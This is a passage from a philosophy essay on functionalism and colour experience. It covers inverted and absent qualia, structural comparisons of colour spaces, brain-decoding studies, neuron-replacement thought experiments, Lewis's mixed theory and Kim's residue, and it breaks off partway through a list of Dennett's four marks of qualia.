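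The perfect square shows why the lemma doesn't settle the matter. If the lists of distances name the colours, red and green have different lists, because red is 1.41 from green and green is 0 from itself. Without the names, their lists are identical. But the named lists define red by means of green and green by means of red, and Shoemaker had already pointed out that nobody can define all the colour qualities this way without circularity. The lemma also concerns objects within a single category. Applying it to Nora and her neighbour together would require relations between her experiences and his, which nobody can observe.

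### A place and what occupies it

Suppose human colours are so irregular that any rearrangement would change the pattern of similarities among them. Then Nora cannot have her neighbours' qualities in a different order and still make all the same judgements as they do. But she might still differ from them by having qualities that none of them has ever had.

Palmer conjectures that behaviour can reveal the relations among a person's experiences, but nothing more about the experiences themselves. He calls this the *isomorphism constraint*. An *isomorphism* pairs the members of one collection with those of another so that the relations within the two collections match. For example, one person might experience all colours less vividly than another, yet give the same answers if she were correspondingly more sensitive to small differences. Palmer even allows that someone might process information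 about wavelengths without experiencing colour at all.

Palmer finds the same limit in mathematics. In the projective geometry of a plane, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. Swapping the words "point" and "line" throughout the theory leaves every theorem true, so the theorems can't determine which things are the points and which are the lines. He thinks behavioural scientists are in a similar position with colour experiences.

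A functionalist can accept this limit on what behaviour reveals and deny that there is anything further to reveal. A chess bishop can be made of wood or ivory, because all that makes it a bishop is the moves it can make and its part in the game. Perhaps a colour quality is likewise nothing more than the role it plays, including its similarities to other colours.

But the network of similarities would be the same for an animal that experiences only a single, unvarying blue and one that experiences only a single, unvarying smell. Each network would have one point and no distances. Yet it is hard to believe that the two experiences would feel the same. A defender can include relations to experiences that the animals *could* have, and Tsuchiya's group does count contrasts with possible experiences. If the animals couldn't have any other experiences, however, the blue has to be compared with experiences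 that other creatures have. Something about the blue experience must then already make it more like some of those than others.

An older objection comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who in 1928 criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman observed that any collection with enough members can have any structure we like. For example, we can assign the six numbers in the last column of the table to the six pairs formed by a cup, a coin, a key and a stamp. This gives the four objects a relation with exactly the structure of the four colours. The relation is artificial, but a claim that *some* relation has this structure doesn't exclude artificial ones, so we learn little more from it than that there are at least four things.

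Hendren and colleagues raise the same difficulty for theories that define felt qualities only by their relations to one another. A defender has to say which relation matters. It can't be distance in space, since someone could hang four lamps in a room so that the distances between them in metres matched the last column, and this wouldn't give any of the lamps a felt quality. A theory that simply assumes the obvious alternative, likeness in felt quality, takes for granted part of what it was supposed to explain.

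Shoemaker's definition identifies the relation by its effect, which is to make people believe that objects are alike. Nothing about the six numbers makes anyone confuse a coin with a key, so the artificial relation doesn't qualify. A functionalist can appeal to causes and effects as well as structure, and so has a better answer to Newman than someone who appeals to structure alone. But this answer still doesn't determine what occupies each place in the structure. If the occupants have natures of their own, those natures are part of the residue that Jaegwon Kim thought functional explanation could not account for.

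Hendren and colleagues give a different answer because they defend *integrated information theory*, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. They propose that each quality also has an internal structure, and that these internal structures make red more similar to orange than to blue. This would specify what occupies each place in the pattern of similarities. But we can't divide redness into parts by introspection, and they admit that their internal structure for a colour is so far only a placeholder.

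### Matching two maps without labels

Researchers who compare two people's colour spaces usually assume that the point for a red card in one corresponds to the point for the same card in the other. Someone who believes in inverted colours denies that. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) found a way to compare colour spaces without assuming this.

Their method is called *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport*. Imagine two maps of the same country that show the towns as dots without names. A patient person could still match the dots by looking for a pairing in which towns that are far apart on one map are equally far apart on the other. In its basic form, the method looks for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch:

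> mismatch = Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* on the first map, and *D′*ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* on the second. A colour on one map can be matched partly with several on the other, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the pairing matches *i* with *k*. The sum covers every combination of two colours from each map.

Suppose, for example, that two people both have the distances between the four invented colours given in the last column of the table. Matching each colour with its namesake gives a mismatch of 0. Matching each person's red with the other's green gives two differences of 0.2 and two of 0.3, whose squares add up to 0.26 if we count each pair of colours once. We would therefore match the namesakes. With the perfect square, both matchings would score 0, so we could not use the method to choose between them.

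Kawakita and colleagues recruited 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, and checked the second group with a version of the Ishihara test, which uses patterns of coloured dots. Participants rated online how different two colours looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour with itself. No participant judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people to make each map. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups, and used the colour labels only afterwards, to check the results. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose best matches on the other map included the same colour.

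| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with normal colour vision | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Both colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| One of each | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Two groups with the same kind of colour vision matched well, and most errors were near misses. Pairs of one colour-blind group and one group with normal vision matched little better than chance, even though a conventional comparison would have made them look rather similar. In one such pair, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two groups with normal vision. Reds and greens were close together on the colour-blind groups' maps, which was probably enough to prevent a good match.

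If everyone in one normal group had seen colours as Nora does, the method should have paired their yellows with the other group's blues. But both groups were random samples from the same population. If one person in ten were like Nora, each group of 128 would contain about thirteen such people. They would distort both maps in much the same way, so the maps could still match. The results are therefore evidence against a difference between the groups, but they don't rule out differences between individuals.

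Comparing individuals takes much more work. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that each person would have to make over 4,000 judgements. Hendren and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Togashi and colleagues that addresses this problem. Some evidence already suggests that people's colour spaces vary. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers built a separate space for each participant from judgements about 58 colours. They found that a person's own space better predicted that person's judgements in further comparisons.

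Even a perfect match between two individuals would leave Palmer's question open. Kawakita and colleagues say that matching structures are necessary for two people to have the same experiences but may not be sufficient. They note that a language model's colour similarities also align with those of people with normal vision, as they reported in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2024), but they don't conclude that the model has experiences. Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion about people. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen quotes *New Scientist* as calling the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same colour experiences.

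A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Reds and greens are related differently for the colour-blind groups than for other people, but we can't infer from this whether the sky looks different to a colour-blind person. Allen notes that a difference at one place in a structure changes relations throughout it. If a quality just *is* its place in the structure, someone who sees red differently must see every other colour differently too. Jackson's Fred, who sees an extra colour in tomatoes, would have an unusual blue merely because it is related to one more colour. A defender of this view can reply that Fred's blue is in nearly the same place as other people's and so feels nearly the same, but she must still explain why a change among the reds should affect the look of the sky at all.

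### Children and adults

If people learned their colour similarities from language, a match between adults who share a language would be less interesting. Young children are a useful comparison because they are still learning colour words. In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which participants rated how similar two colours looked on a four-level scale. The task used simple pictures and no colour names. According to BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, the children were Japanese and Chinese, and their cultural difference seemed to have little effect.

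The children's structures closely resembled the adults'. Moriguchi says in Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) that this surprised the researchers, because children's understanding and use of colour names change so much with age. The researchers also found subtle differences between age groups, which they attributed to developing colour categories and to the distinction between warm and cool colours.

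Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, doubt that the age differences Moriguchi and colleagues found are real. They simulated children's answers by adding random errors to adults' answers from that study. The simulated three-year-olds answered at random 20 per cent of the time and the simulated twelve-year-olds 5 per cent of the time, with some further variation in their ratings. This reproduced the age differences.

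Careless errors can make children seem to see colours differently from adults because the rating scale has ends. Suppose an adult always gives a pair of colours the lowest rating, 1. A child sees the pair in the same way but picks a number from 1 to 4 at random one time in five. Her random answers average 2.5, so her overall average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. This criticism removes the evidence that colour similarities change with age, but it is compatible with the main finding that children and adults are alike.

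Bosten and Franklin also raise a more general objection, which applies to the study of adults too. Models of basic colour signals in the visual system can predict similarity judgements well, and a change at any stage from the cones to the cortex could alter those judgements. They conclude that a similarity task can't isolate whatever is specific to felt quality. Kawakita and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that the judgements may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. A functionalist may doubt that felt quality is a separate process that a better task could isolate, but then she can't use the similarity task as independent evidence that similarity fixes felt quality.

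### Reading colours across brains

In *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, Bannert and Bartels (2025) compared people's brains instead of their judgements. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow, to record how the brains of 15 people with normal colour vision responded to red, green and yellow at two levels of brightness.

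Brains differ in shape, so the researchers first aligned them using responses to black-and-white patterns in different parts of the visual field. They then trained a simple classifier on some participants' responses to colours and used it to predict which colours other participants were seeing. ZME Science reports that the predictions were accurate in several visual areas, including V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and hV4, further along. Each area responded to the colours with its own spatial pattern, and *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, reports that these patterns were consistent from person to person.

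This goes beyond a match between similarity judgements because it is evidence about realizers. The evidence is limited, since three colours are too few to test most of the colour space. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* adds that the scans measure activity over millimetres of tissue and may miss finer differences in how neurons respond. People who think the realizer fixes felt quality can take the results as a modest reason to believe that colours feel alike to different people, and so can people who think the role fixes it, because ordinary people share both role and realizer. Bannert says the study can't tell us whether one person's red looks the same as another's, and Bartels says much the same in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*.

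Palmer explains why more detailed brain research would face the same problem. To find out which differences between brains affect felt quality, researchers would need to know whose felt qualities differ, and they can't learn this from behaviour if the relations among the qualities are the same. He suggests looking for changes within one person instead. He imagines a drug called invertacillin, which makes the medium- and long-wavelength cones exchange pigments. Someone who took it would presumably report that blood now looked green and grass red. Researchers could identify what the drug had done to her eyes, search for people who had been born that way, and infer that those people see blood as she now does.

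Palmer stresses that this would be an inference, not an observation. It assumes that differences in experience come from ordinary biological differences, and that the researchers have found all the relevant ones, which he thinks is very unlikely in practice. Like Owen's report about the sky, it also relies on the drug not affecting memory. A functionalist can also repeat her reply about pseudonormal vision, that a brain state may feel different to someone if it has had a different role in them since birth.

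## Would the felt quality survive if neurons were replaced by chips?

Ordinary people share both the role of a colour sensation and the physical state that fills that role, so philosophers have tried to separate the two in thought experiments. They keep a brain's organisation the same, change what it is made of, and ask whether the sky would still look blue to its owner, or look any way at all.

### A brain of a billion people

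Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines a body that looks human but has a head full of little men. Lights in the head show what the senses are receiving, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter. Together the men carry out a machine table that describes a real person, with each man handling one square. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to "M" when the card shows "G" and light 17 comes on. No man needs to know more than his own job, yet the body responds to everything as the person would.

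In a second version, Block gives the men's jobs to the people of China, who then numbered about a billion. Each has a two-way radio that connects them to other citizens and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current letter. For an hour, the system has the same functional organisation as the person. Functionalism therefore implies that if the person has a headache or sees a blue sky, so does the system. Block doubts that being this system would feel like anything. Philosophers call a functional duplicate with no experience a case of *absent qualia*.

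A nation would be far too slow to hold a conversation, but Block doesn't think this matters, since we might meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless until we watched them on time-lapse film. Size is a more serious difficulty. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a table complex enough to describe a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people, which nobody can picture. The number is much smaller if each person imitates a neuron instead of a square in the table. The human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, so about a hundred times China's population would be enough.

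A functionalist can also point out that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to see blue than a crowd with radios. Block replies that we know we have both brains and experiences, so we have to accept that brains can produce experiences, however odd that seems. We don't know that the nation has experiences, and we can't infer that it feels pain from its wincing, because its designers built its body to wince as we do. Block argues that functionalists therefore owe us a reason to accept that the nation has experiences, a strange consequence of their theory, though his argument doesn't prove that it feels nothing.

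### Could a state without quality do the same job?

Shoemaker had already argued in 1975 that any state with the same role as a felt state must have some felt quality, though perhaps a different one. A pain normally makes someone believe that she feels a certain way. If a state with no felt quality had exactly the same role as pain, it would produce the same belief and the same groans, so neither her behaviour nor her introspection could reveal that the quality was missing. Nobody could then know that her own pains had a felt quality, since she would believe it either way, and Shoemaker thought this was absurd.

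Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

According to one argument, absent qualia are impossible. If they were possible, the felt quality of a pain would make no difference to what the pain causes. But nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state causes, and people do know about the felt quality of their pains.

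Block rejects the first step of Shoemaker's argument, which treats the quality of a sensation like the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer, with no effect on how the computer works. Block compares the quality to the liquid in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could have the same functional organisation, but the hydraulic one would still depend on its liquid. In the same way, the quality of a real pain may be what makes a person groan, even if an "ersatz pain" in the nation-sized brain produces the same groan by radio.

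This reply succeeds against the argument as Block states it, but it doesn't answer Shoemaker's worry, also raised by the swamp duplicate, about how anyone knows that her own pain isn't ersatz. Block could answer that her belief counts as knowledge because the quality caused it, just as someone can know by sight that a mug is in front of her even though a hallucination might have convinced her equally well. He also thinks the body with a little man in its head seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. If it does lack thoughts, it can't have false beliefs about its own pain. Shoemaker defended his conclusion again in a reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*.

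### Replacing neurons one at a time

Disputes about the nation-sized brain tend to end in a clash of intuitions. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to get further by turning a brain into its duplicate through a long series of small changes. He defends a *principle of organisational invariance*:

> If a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has experiences with exactly the same felt quality.

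A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of all the components. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers usually takes neurons as the components. Two systems being compared must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping person doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

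Suppose Dave is watching a basketball game with a headache. The players wear bright red and yellow, and the crowd is shouting. Robot has the same organisation in silicon chips but, we assume, no experience at all. The argument is meant to show that this assumption is implausible:

Suppose surgeons replace Dave's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did, until Dave is a copy of Robot. His organisation never changes, so at every stage he makes the same judgements as he would have made without the surgery. If Robot has no experiences, Dave's vivid experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many. It is implausible that replacing one neuron would make vivid experience vanish, and also implausible that his experience would fade while he remained certain that it was vivid. So Robot probably does have experiences.

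Chalmers supports step 4 by arguing that a sudden disappearance would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. Step 5 concerns someone halfway through the series, whom he calls Joe. The red shirts look a tepid pink to Joe, and the shouting is only a distant rumble, but he praises the bright colours and may even complain about the noise. Joe is awake and rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but they also stop functioning as they do when awake.

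The philosopher John Searle suggested in 1992 that the patient might instead realise he was going blind, but hear his own voice telling the doctors that he could see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be the new belief that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the other neurons used to do. The patient's thoughts would have to change without any change in how his brain worked, which is much harder to accept than a change in how a colour looks to him.

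If Dave's neurons were replaced in the same steps by people with radios, the result would be the nation-sized brain. Chalmers therefore concludes that a population with the right organisation would have experiences too.

### A switch between blue and yellow

This argument leaves open whether Robot's experiences are like Dave's. If the sky looked blue to Dave and yellow to Robot, someone halfway between them might see a colour in between, just as vividly, and make no mistake about how vivid it was. Chalmers has a second argument for this case. His own example uses red and blue, but it works the same way with blue and yellow:

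Suppose that the sky looks blue to Dave and yellow to his silicon duplicate. Imagine nine more systems between them, whose brains are 10 per cent silicon, 20 per cent silicon and so on. Blue and yellow are so different that at least two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, let these neighbours be Dave and Bill, who differ only in one circuit, made of neurons in Dave and chips in Bill. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Dave's head, next to his own, with a switch that puts one or the other in control. When they flip the switch, Dave becomes like Bill, so the sky changes colour before his eyes. But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so Dave notices nothing, however often they flip the switch.

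Chalmers calls this *dancing qualia*. He finds it extremely implausible that the sky could switch back and forth between two very different colours while a rational person watched it closely and noticed nothing. He concludes that the colour would not change, and therefore that Dave's duplicate sees the same blue as Dave.

To illustrate step 2 with invented figures, suppose that blue and yellow are 100 units apart and that people notice any difference greater than 2 units. Ten steps from blue to yellow must then include one of at least 10 units, which people would notice. But an inversion of only 15 units could happen in ten unnoticeable steps of 1.5. Chalmers accepts that his argument doesn't exclude such slight inversions, though he thinks it would be odd if only these were naturally possible. Replacing half the brain at once wouldn't help detect them, because the result might be a new person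 with nothing to compare. But if colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could replace that whole area and test for even a small inversion.

A theory like Dretske's, in which a sensation's quality depends on evolutionary history, also escapes the argument, because flipping a switch doesn't alter anyone's past. The argument is a bigger problem for Shoemaker, who accepted that two functional duplicates might have inverted colours but thought it incoherent to suppose that one person's colours could invert without any possibility of detection. If the dancing argument's steps are sound, the first possibility leads to the second.

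### A law of nature, not a definition

Chalmers claims that under the actual laws of nature, systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. He does not conclude that felt quality *is* a functional role. He thinks inverted and absent qualia remain logically possible, since the stories about Joe and the switch make sense even if nothing like them could happen.

He adds that the arguments wouldn't establish a definition even if those stories were contradictory. They start from the observation that Dave's brain gives him experiences, so at most they would show that *if* one system with Dave's organisation sees blue, every such system does. They wouldn't explain why anything with that organisation must see blue, or have any experience at all.

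Chalmers calls his position *nonreductive functionalism*. It is compatible with some forms of physicalism and some forms of property dualism, the view that experience is a property beyond the physical ones. The length of a metal bar depends on its temperature, but length is not a kind of temperature. Similarly, the principle of invariance states that felt quality depends on organisation, without settling whether the two are the same thing.

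The principle doesn't weaken Block and Fodor's argument against identifying quality with a role, and neither does the law they considered in 1972. The principle also doesn't support the signalling account. The parcel sorter and a person can both signal blue, but their organisations are very different, so we can't use the principle to determine whether their states feel alike.

### Would Dave have to notice?

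Both arguments assume that a rational person who is paying attention can tell if her experience is dim or changes a great deal. People do sometimes miss large changes. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions, and another man took his place while two people carried a door between him and the pedestrian. About half the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing. But they would probably have noticed if someone had warned them to expect a change. Dave would notice nothing even if he knew exactly when the switch would flip and was staring at the sky when it did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that he could miss a change in his experience.

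Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, has a better objection. Noticing a change is something the brain does. If the front of Dave's brain receives exactly the same signals from the back after the switch, he has no new information for introspection, so Schwitzgebel sees nothing absurd in the idea that Dave would miss a real difference in experience.

Chalmers says that if surgeons performed the experiment on him, he would report that the colour stayed the same and would become even more convinced that organisation determines quality. But he would report this even if the colour changed, because the surgeons preserve everything that leads to his reports. The experiment could not support his principle, since it would show only that his judgements had not changed. The argument therefore has to rest on what we already know about the connection between experience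 and judgement.

We know that experience is connected to brain function from people in whom the two change together. That connection may not hold when chips replace neurons and function stays fixed. *Hidden Qualia* raises a related doubt about whether introspection reveals every felt quality. We found all our standard examples by introspecting, so we can't infer from them that introspection misses none.

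Block later questioned whether Joe is as healthy as Chalmers supposes. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), Block thinks it natural to say that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning, since it gives him false beliefs about nearly all his experiences. Chalmers counts it as healthy because it works just as Dave's does. But this assumes that health is only a matter of functional organisation, which his opponents need not accept. Some real patients are also badly wrong about their experience, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that patients who deny their blindness have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as Dave.

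Chalmers also warns against giving up his assumption. The molecules in our brains change constantly while our neurons keep their roles. If felt quality depended on such details, the colours we experience might be changing all the time without our knowledge. A critic can reply that quality depends on some feature that all working neurons share and chips lack, so ordinary changes in the brain don't affect it, but the critic would still have to say what that feature is.

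### When does a brain stop being a brain?

Mogensen looks for a way to resist the fading argument without claiming that Joe is mistaken about his experience. Suppose an experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, not just a pattern that could occur in any material. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but the statue is never a bronze of anyone else.

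On this view, at some stage it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience. So he never mistakes a dim experience for a vivid one. Joe will still insist that he is conscious, but Mogensen doesn't think this conflicts with anything we have observed, because nobody has an uncontroversial example of someone who is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

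This reply faces a problem if the surgeons replace only the neurons that deal with vision. Joe might then lose his sight but keep his hearing and his headache, without being aware that he is blind. To avoid this result, Mogensen relies on *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, Joe's remaining neurons can't produce a separate experience of sound, so he doesn't end up with Dave's experience minus the colours. Chalmers himself accepts a version of holism, with some reservations. Some people reject it because they think areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by themselves. But people might be unable to report such experience, which casts doubt on the assumption that they can always judge their experiences correctly.

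Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen therefore has a second reply for those who think there must be an exact point at which a brain stops being a brain. Suppose someone writes repeatedly, each time more faintly, that Teru's socks are bright yellow. The writing fades, but the socks it describes remain bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read. Similarly, the physical basis of Dave's experience might deteriorate while the colours he experiences stay vivid, until replacing one more neuron ends the experience.

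Sebastián and Martínez defended a sudden disappearance in 2024 with a mathematical model, which Mogensen discusses. In the model, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

> d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, experience can remain stable with a vividness of 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, the stable level falls to about 0.71. Below that, the only stable level is 0, so losing a few more neurons makes experience collapse. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness follows this equation. He adds that *H* still passes through all the values between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, so the model doesn't avoid fading altogether.

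Mogensen reports that Chalmers now regards the fading argument as stronger than the dancing one, so an answer to it matters. But Mogensen's answer concerns whether a silicon duplicate has any experience, so it doesn't support the view that the duplicate sees yellow where Dave sees blue.

### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Perhaps no chip could replace a neuron exactly. A neuron responds to chemicals as well as electrical signals, and a chip might need to reproduce much of this activity to leave the brain's organisation unchanged. Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with the hypothesis that only a system of neurons and similar cells could have a conscious brain's organisation. Chalmers answers that his principle would still be true, since it concerns only what would happen if two systems shared an organisation. But it might then apply only to brains, and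 we couldn't use it to draw conclusions about chips.

The answer depends largely on what the replacement has to preserve. Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that matching a system's inputs and outputs is not enough. A lookup table, which lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs, could match a brain's responses without having anything like its internal workings. They conclude that *if* consciousness depends on a system's own internal causal organisation, anything with the same organisation will have the same conscious properties. They don't claim to refute the view that consciousness depends on chemistry, metabolism or electromagnetic fields instead. Chalmers's thought experiments were meant to give us a reason to accept that it depends on causal organisation.

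The lookup table is also a problem for the dancing argument. Suppose the second circuit in Dave's head is a lookup table that sends the rest of his brain exactly the signals his neurons would have sent. When the surgeons flip the switch, the rest of his brain carries on as before and he reports no change. If a rational and attentive person would notice any large change in his experience, the sky must still look blue to Dave, even though the table lacks the internal organisation of the neurons it replaces. Chalmers can reply that his principle doesn't cover this case, because Dave's fine-grained organisation has changed. But if he thinks the sky might now look different to Dave, he can't also treat Dave's failure to notice a change as good evidence that the chips preserved the colour.

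## What can a functionalist say about the quality that seems left out?

If Chalmers is right, a law of nature ties felt quality to functional organisation. But the law leaves open what that quality is, so critics can still object that functionalists have left out the blueness of the sky. Functionalists can concede part of this by attributing felt quality to whatever fills a functional role, or by admitting that some felt quality has no such role. Or they can deny that anything is missing and explain why something seems to be missing.

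### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes a madman and a Martian. The madman's pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, turns his mind to mathematics, and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to get rid of it. The Martian groans and pulls away when pinched, but he has no neurons, and the pinch inflates small cavities in his feet. Lewis thought both might be in pain. A theory that requires pain to play its usual role in each individual excludes the madman, and a theory that identifies pain with a human brain state excludes the Martian.

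Lewis's solution, which philosophers call the *mixed theory*, uses both the role and the realizer:

> A creature is in pain if and only if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population.

The madman is in the state that plays this role in human beings, although the state doesn't play it in him. The inflated cavities play this role in Martians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* credits Lewis with reconciling the motivations for the identity theory with those for functionalism.

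Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the population. For Nora, whose colours have been inverted since birth, they point in different directions:

| Consideration | Human beings in general | People like Nora |
|---|---|---|
| The population is us, since the word is ours | Yes | No |
| Nora belongs to it | Yes | Yes |
| Nora is not exceptional in it | No | Yes |
| It is a natural kind, such as a species | Yes | Perhaps |

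Suppose the sky puts Nora in the brain state that lemons cause in other people. Among human beings in general, that state plays the role of a yellow sensation, but among people like Nora it plays the role of a blue one. Lewis thought that someone like Nora has a yellow sensation in one good sense and a blue sensation in another, and that nothing makes either answer the correct one.

This is awkward for Lewis because he refused to separate what a sensation is from how it feels. He wrote that a theory of what makes a state pain is inescapably a theory of how that state feels. On this view, if nothing settles whether Nora's sensation is blue or yellow, nothing settles how the sky looks to her. Yet it presumably looks some definite way to her. Lewis could answer that she is in a definite brain state and that only our words for it are unsettled. But then the sky's definite look seems to come from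 the brain state, and its functional role only helps us name that state.

The mixed theory also makes a person's sensations depend on other people. If most people had been born like Nora, her state would clearly have been a blue sensation, though nothing in her would have been different. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that whether someone feels pain depends partly on what happens in others, and he calls his view a compromise.

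*Of Mice and Madmen* argues that the indeterminacy affects everyone. A state's typical role is statistical, and reclassifying one person's states hardly changes the statistics. We could, for example, group an ordinary man's state when he looks at the sky with other people's states when they look at lemons. The group would still have the typical causes and effects of a yellow sensation, because he is one person among billions. Lewis's method would then fail to settle whether he was experiencing blue, red or green. The paper doesn't treat this as a reason to reject analytic functionalism, and a follower of Lewis can insist that only physically similar states belong together. But physical similarity would then determine much of what Lewis meant the role to determine.

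Functional role still matters in the mixed theory, because it determines which state the word "pain" picks out in a population. But Lewis gives up the claim that two people with the same functional organisation must feel the same. They might belong to different populations, or one of them might be an exception in his own population.

### Giving the quality to the realizer

Block attributes felt quality to the realizer, the physical system that carries out the function, without appealing to a population. One theory holds that a representation becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems. *A Role for Qualia* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes Block asking in 2001 how anyone knows that the broadcasting makes it conscious, rather than something about the human biology that does the broadcasting.

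On Block's view, the sky looks to Nora as lemons look to her neighbours because the same kind of brain state is responsible for both experiences. The quality can also have effects, as the liquid in his hydraulic computer does. If he is right, functionalists can still explain how people recognise blue things, learn the word "blue" and form beliefs about the sky, but they can't explain felt quality, which was the hard part.

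Block's view has problems too. A brain state has many physical properties, including its chemistry, location and signal timing, and someone has to find out which is the blue quality. People's reports won't settle this if several properties always occur together. It is also unclear why any of these properties should feel like blue. Block can reply that nobody asks why water is H2O. But chemists can explain from the structure of H2O why water is liquid at room temperature, and nobody can yet explain in a similar way why a pattern of nerve signals feels like blue. Also, if felt quality depends on human biology, the Martian's groans are poor evidence that he feels anything.

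### Kim's residue

Jaegwon Kim conceded less in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He argued that functionalists can account for the differences and similarities among qualities, since these affect what people can sort and match. Shoemaker had said much the same about similarity. But Kim thought no functional definition could capture a quality's intrinsic character. For example, Nora has to tell a red traffic light from a green one to drive safely, but it doesn't matter which quality each light gives her as long as the two differ.

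Kim also held that a physical event, such as the movement of Nora's foot towards the brake, has a sufficient physical cause if it has any cause. Her decision to stop can be part of that cause because something in her brain realizes it. But if the intrinsic character of red is neither physical nor functional, it has no causal power. Kim accepted this conclusion. He thought the loss was small, because physicalism would still be true of almost everything else about the mind.

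Kim's view seems to give up more when we ask how anyone could know about the residue, the intrinsic character of experience that functionalism leaves out. On this view, when Nora says that the sky looks like *this*, the character she is trying to describe plays no part in making her say it. It also doesn't cause her belief that she has such an experience, or her memory of yesterday's sky. Kim could say that people know the character of their experiences without being affected by it, but such knowledge would be unlike most other knowledge.

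It is also hard to see how the differences among qualities could have a causal role if the qualities themselves have none. Two towers differ in height only because each has a height, and if their heights had no effects, the difference between them could hardly have any. Kim can answer that the brain states accompanying the qualities also differ, and that those differences explain how people sort colours. But this gives a causal role only to the differences between brain states, not to the differences between intrinsic qualities.

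Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, cite Kim for the claim that qualia resist functional explanation, but they conclude, far more radically, that experience is fundamental and that the physical world is how experience appears. This removes the residue that Kim's account leaves unexplained, but it means giving up both physicalism and functionalism.

What functional analysis leaves out, if anything, may not be a quale in the sense that critics intend. Txapartegi (2006), in *Functionalism and the Qualia Wars*, compares the usual argument to a filter. Philosophers remove everything about an experience that they can describe functionally, and call whatever remains qualia. One of his examples is an experiment that Crane and Piantanida published in 1983, in which the brain filled in part of the visual field using contradictory colour information. On one interpretation, people experienced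 a colour that ordinary stimulation of the eye can't produce.

Such a colour may not represent any property that objects have, but Txapartegi denies that it is therefore purely inner. A colour experience can be directed at a place in front of the viewer without representing the surface there as having that colour. He therefore accepts that functional analysis leaves something out but still rejects qualia. His argument gives a good reason not to treat every failure of functionalism as evidence for qualia, though it doesn't help functionalists explain what they have left out.

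### Does anything have the four marks?

Dennett thinks functionalists should concede nothing. He takes qualia to be properties with four marks:

- They are *ineffable*, because nobody can tell another person exactly how the sky looks to her.
- They are *intrinsic*, which also seems to make them simple, with no parts to describe.
- They are *private*, because no outside test can reveal them or compare one person's with another's.
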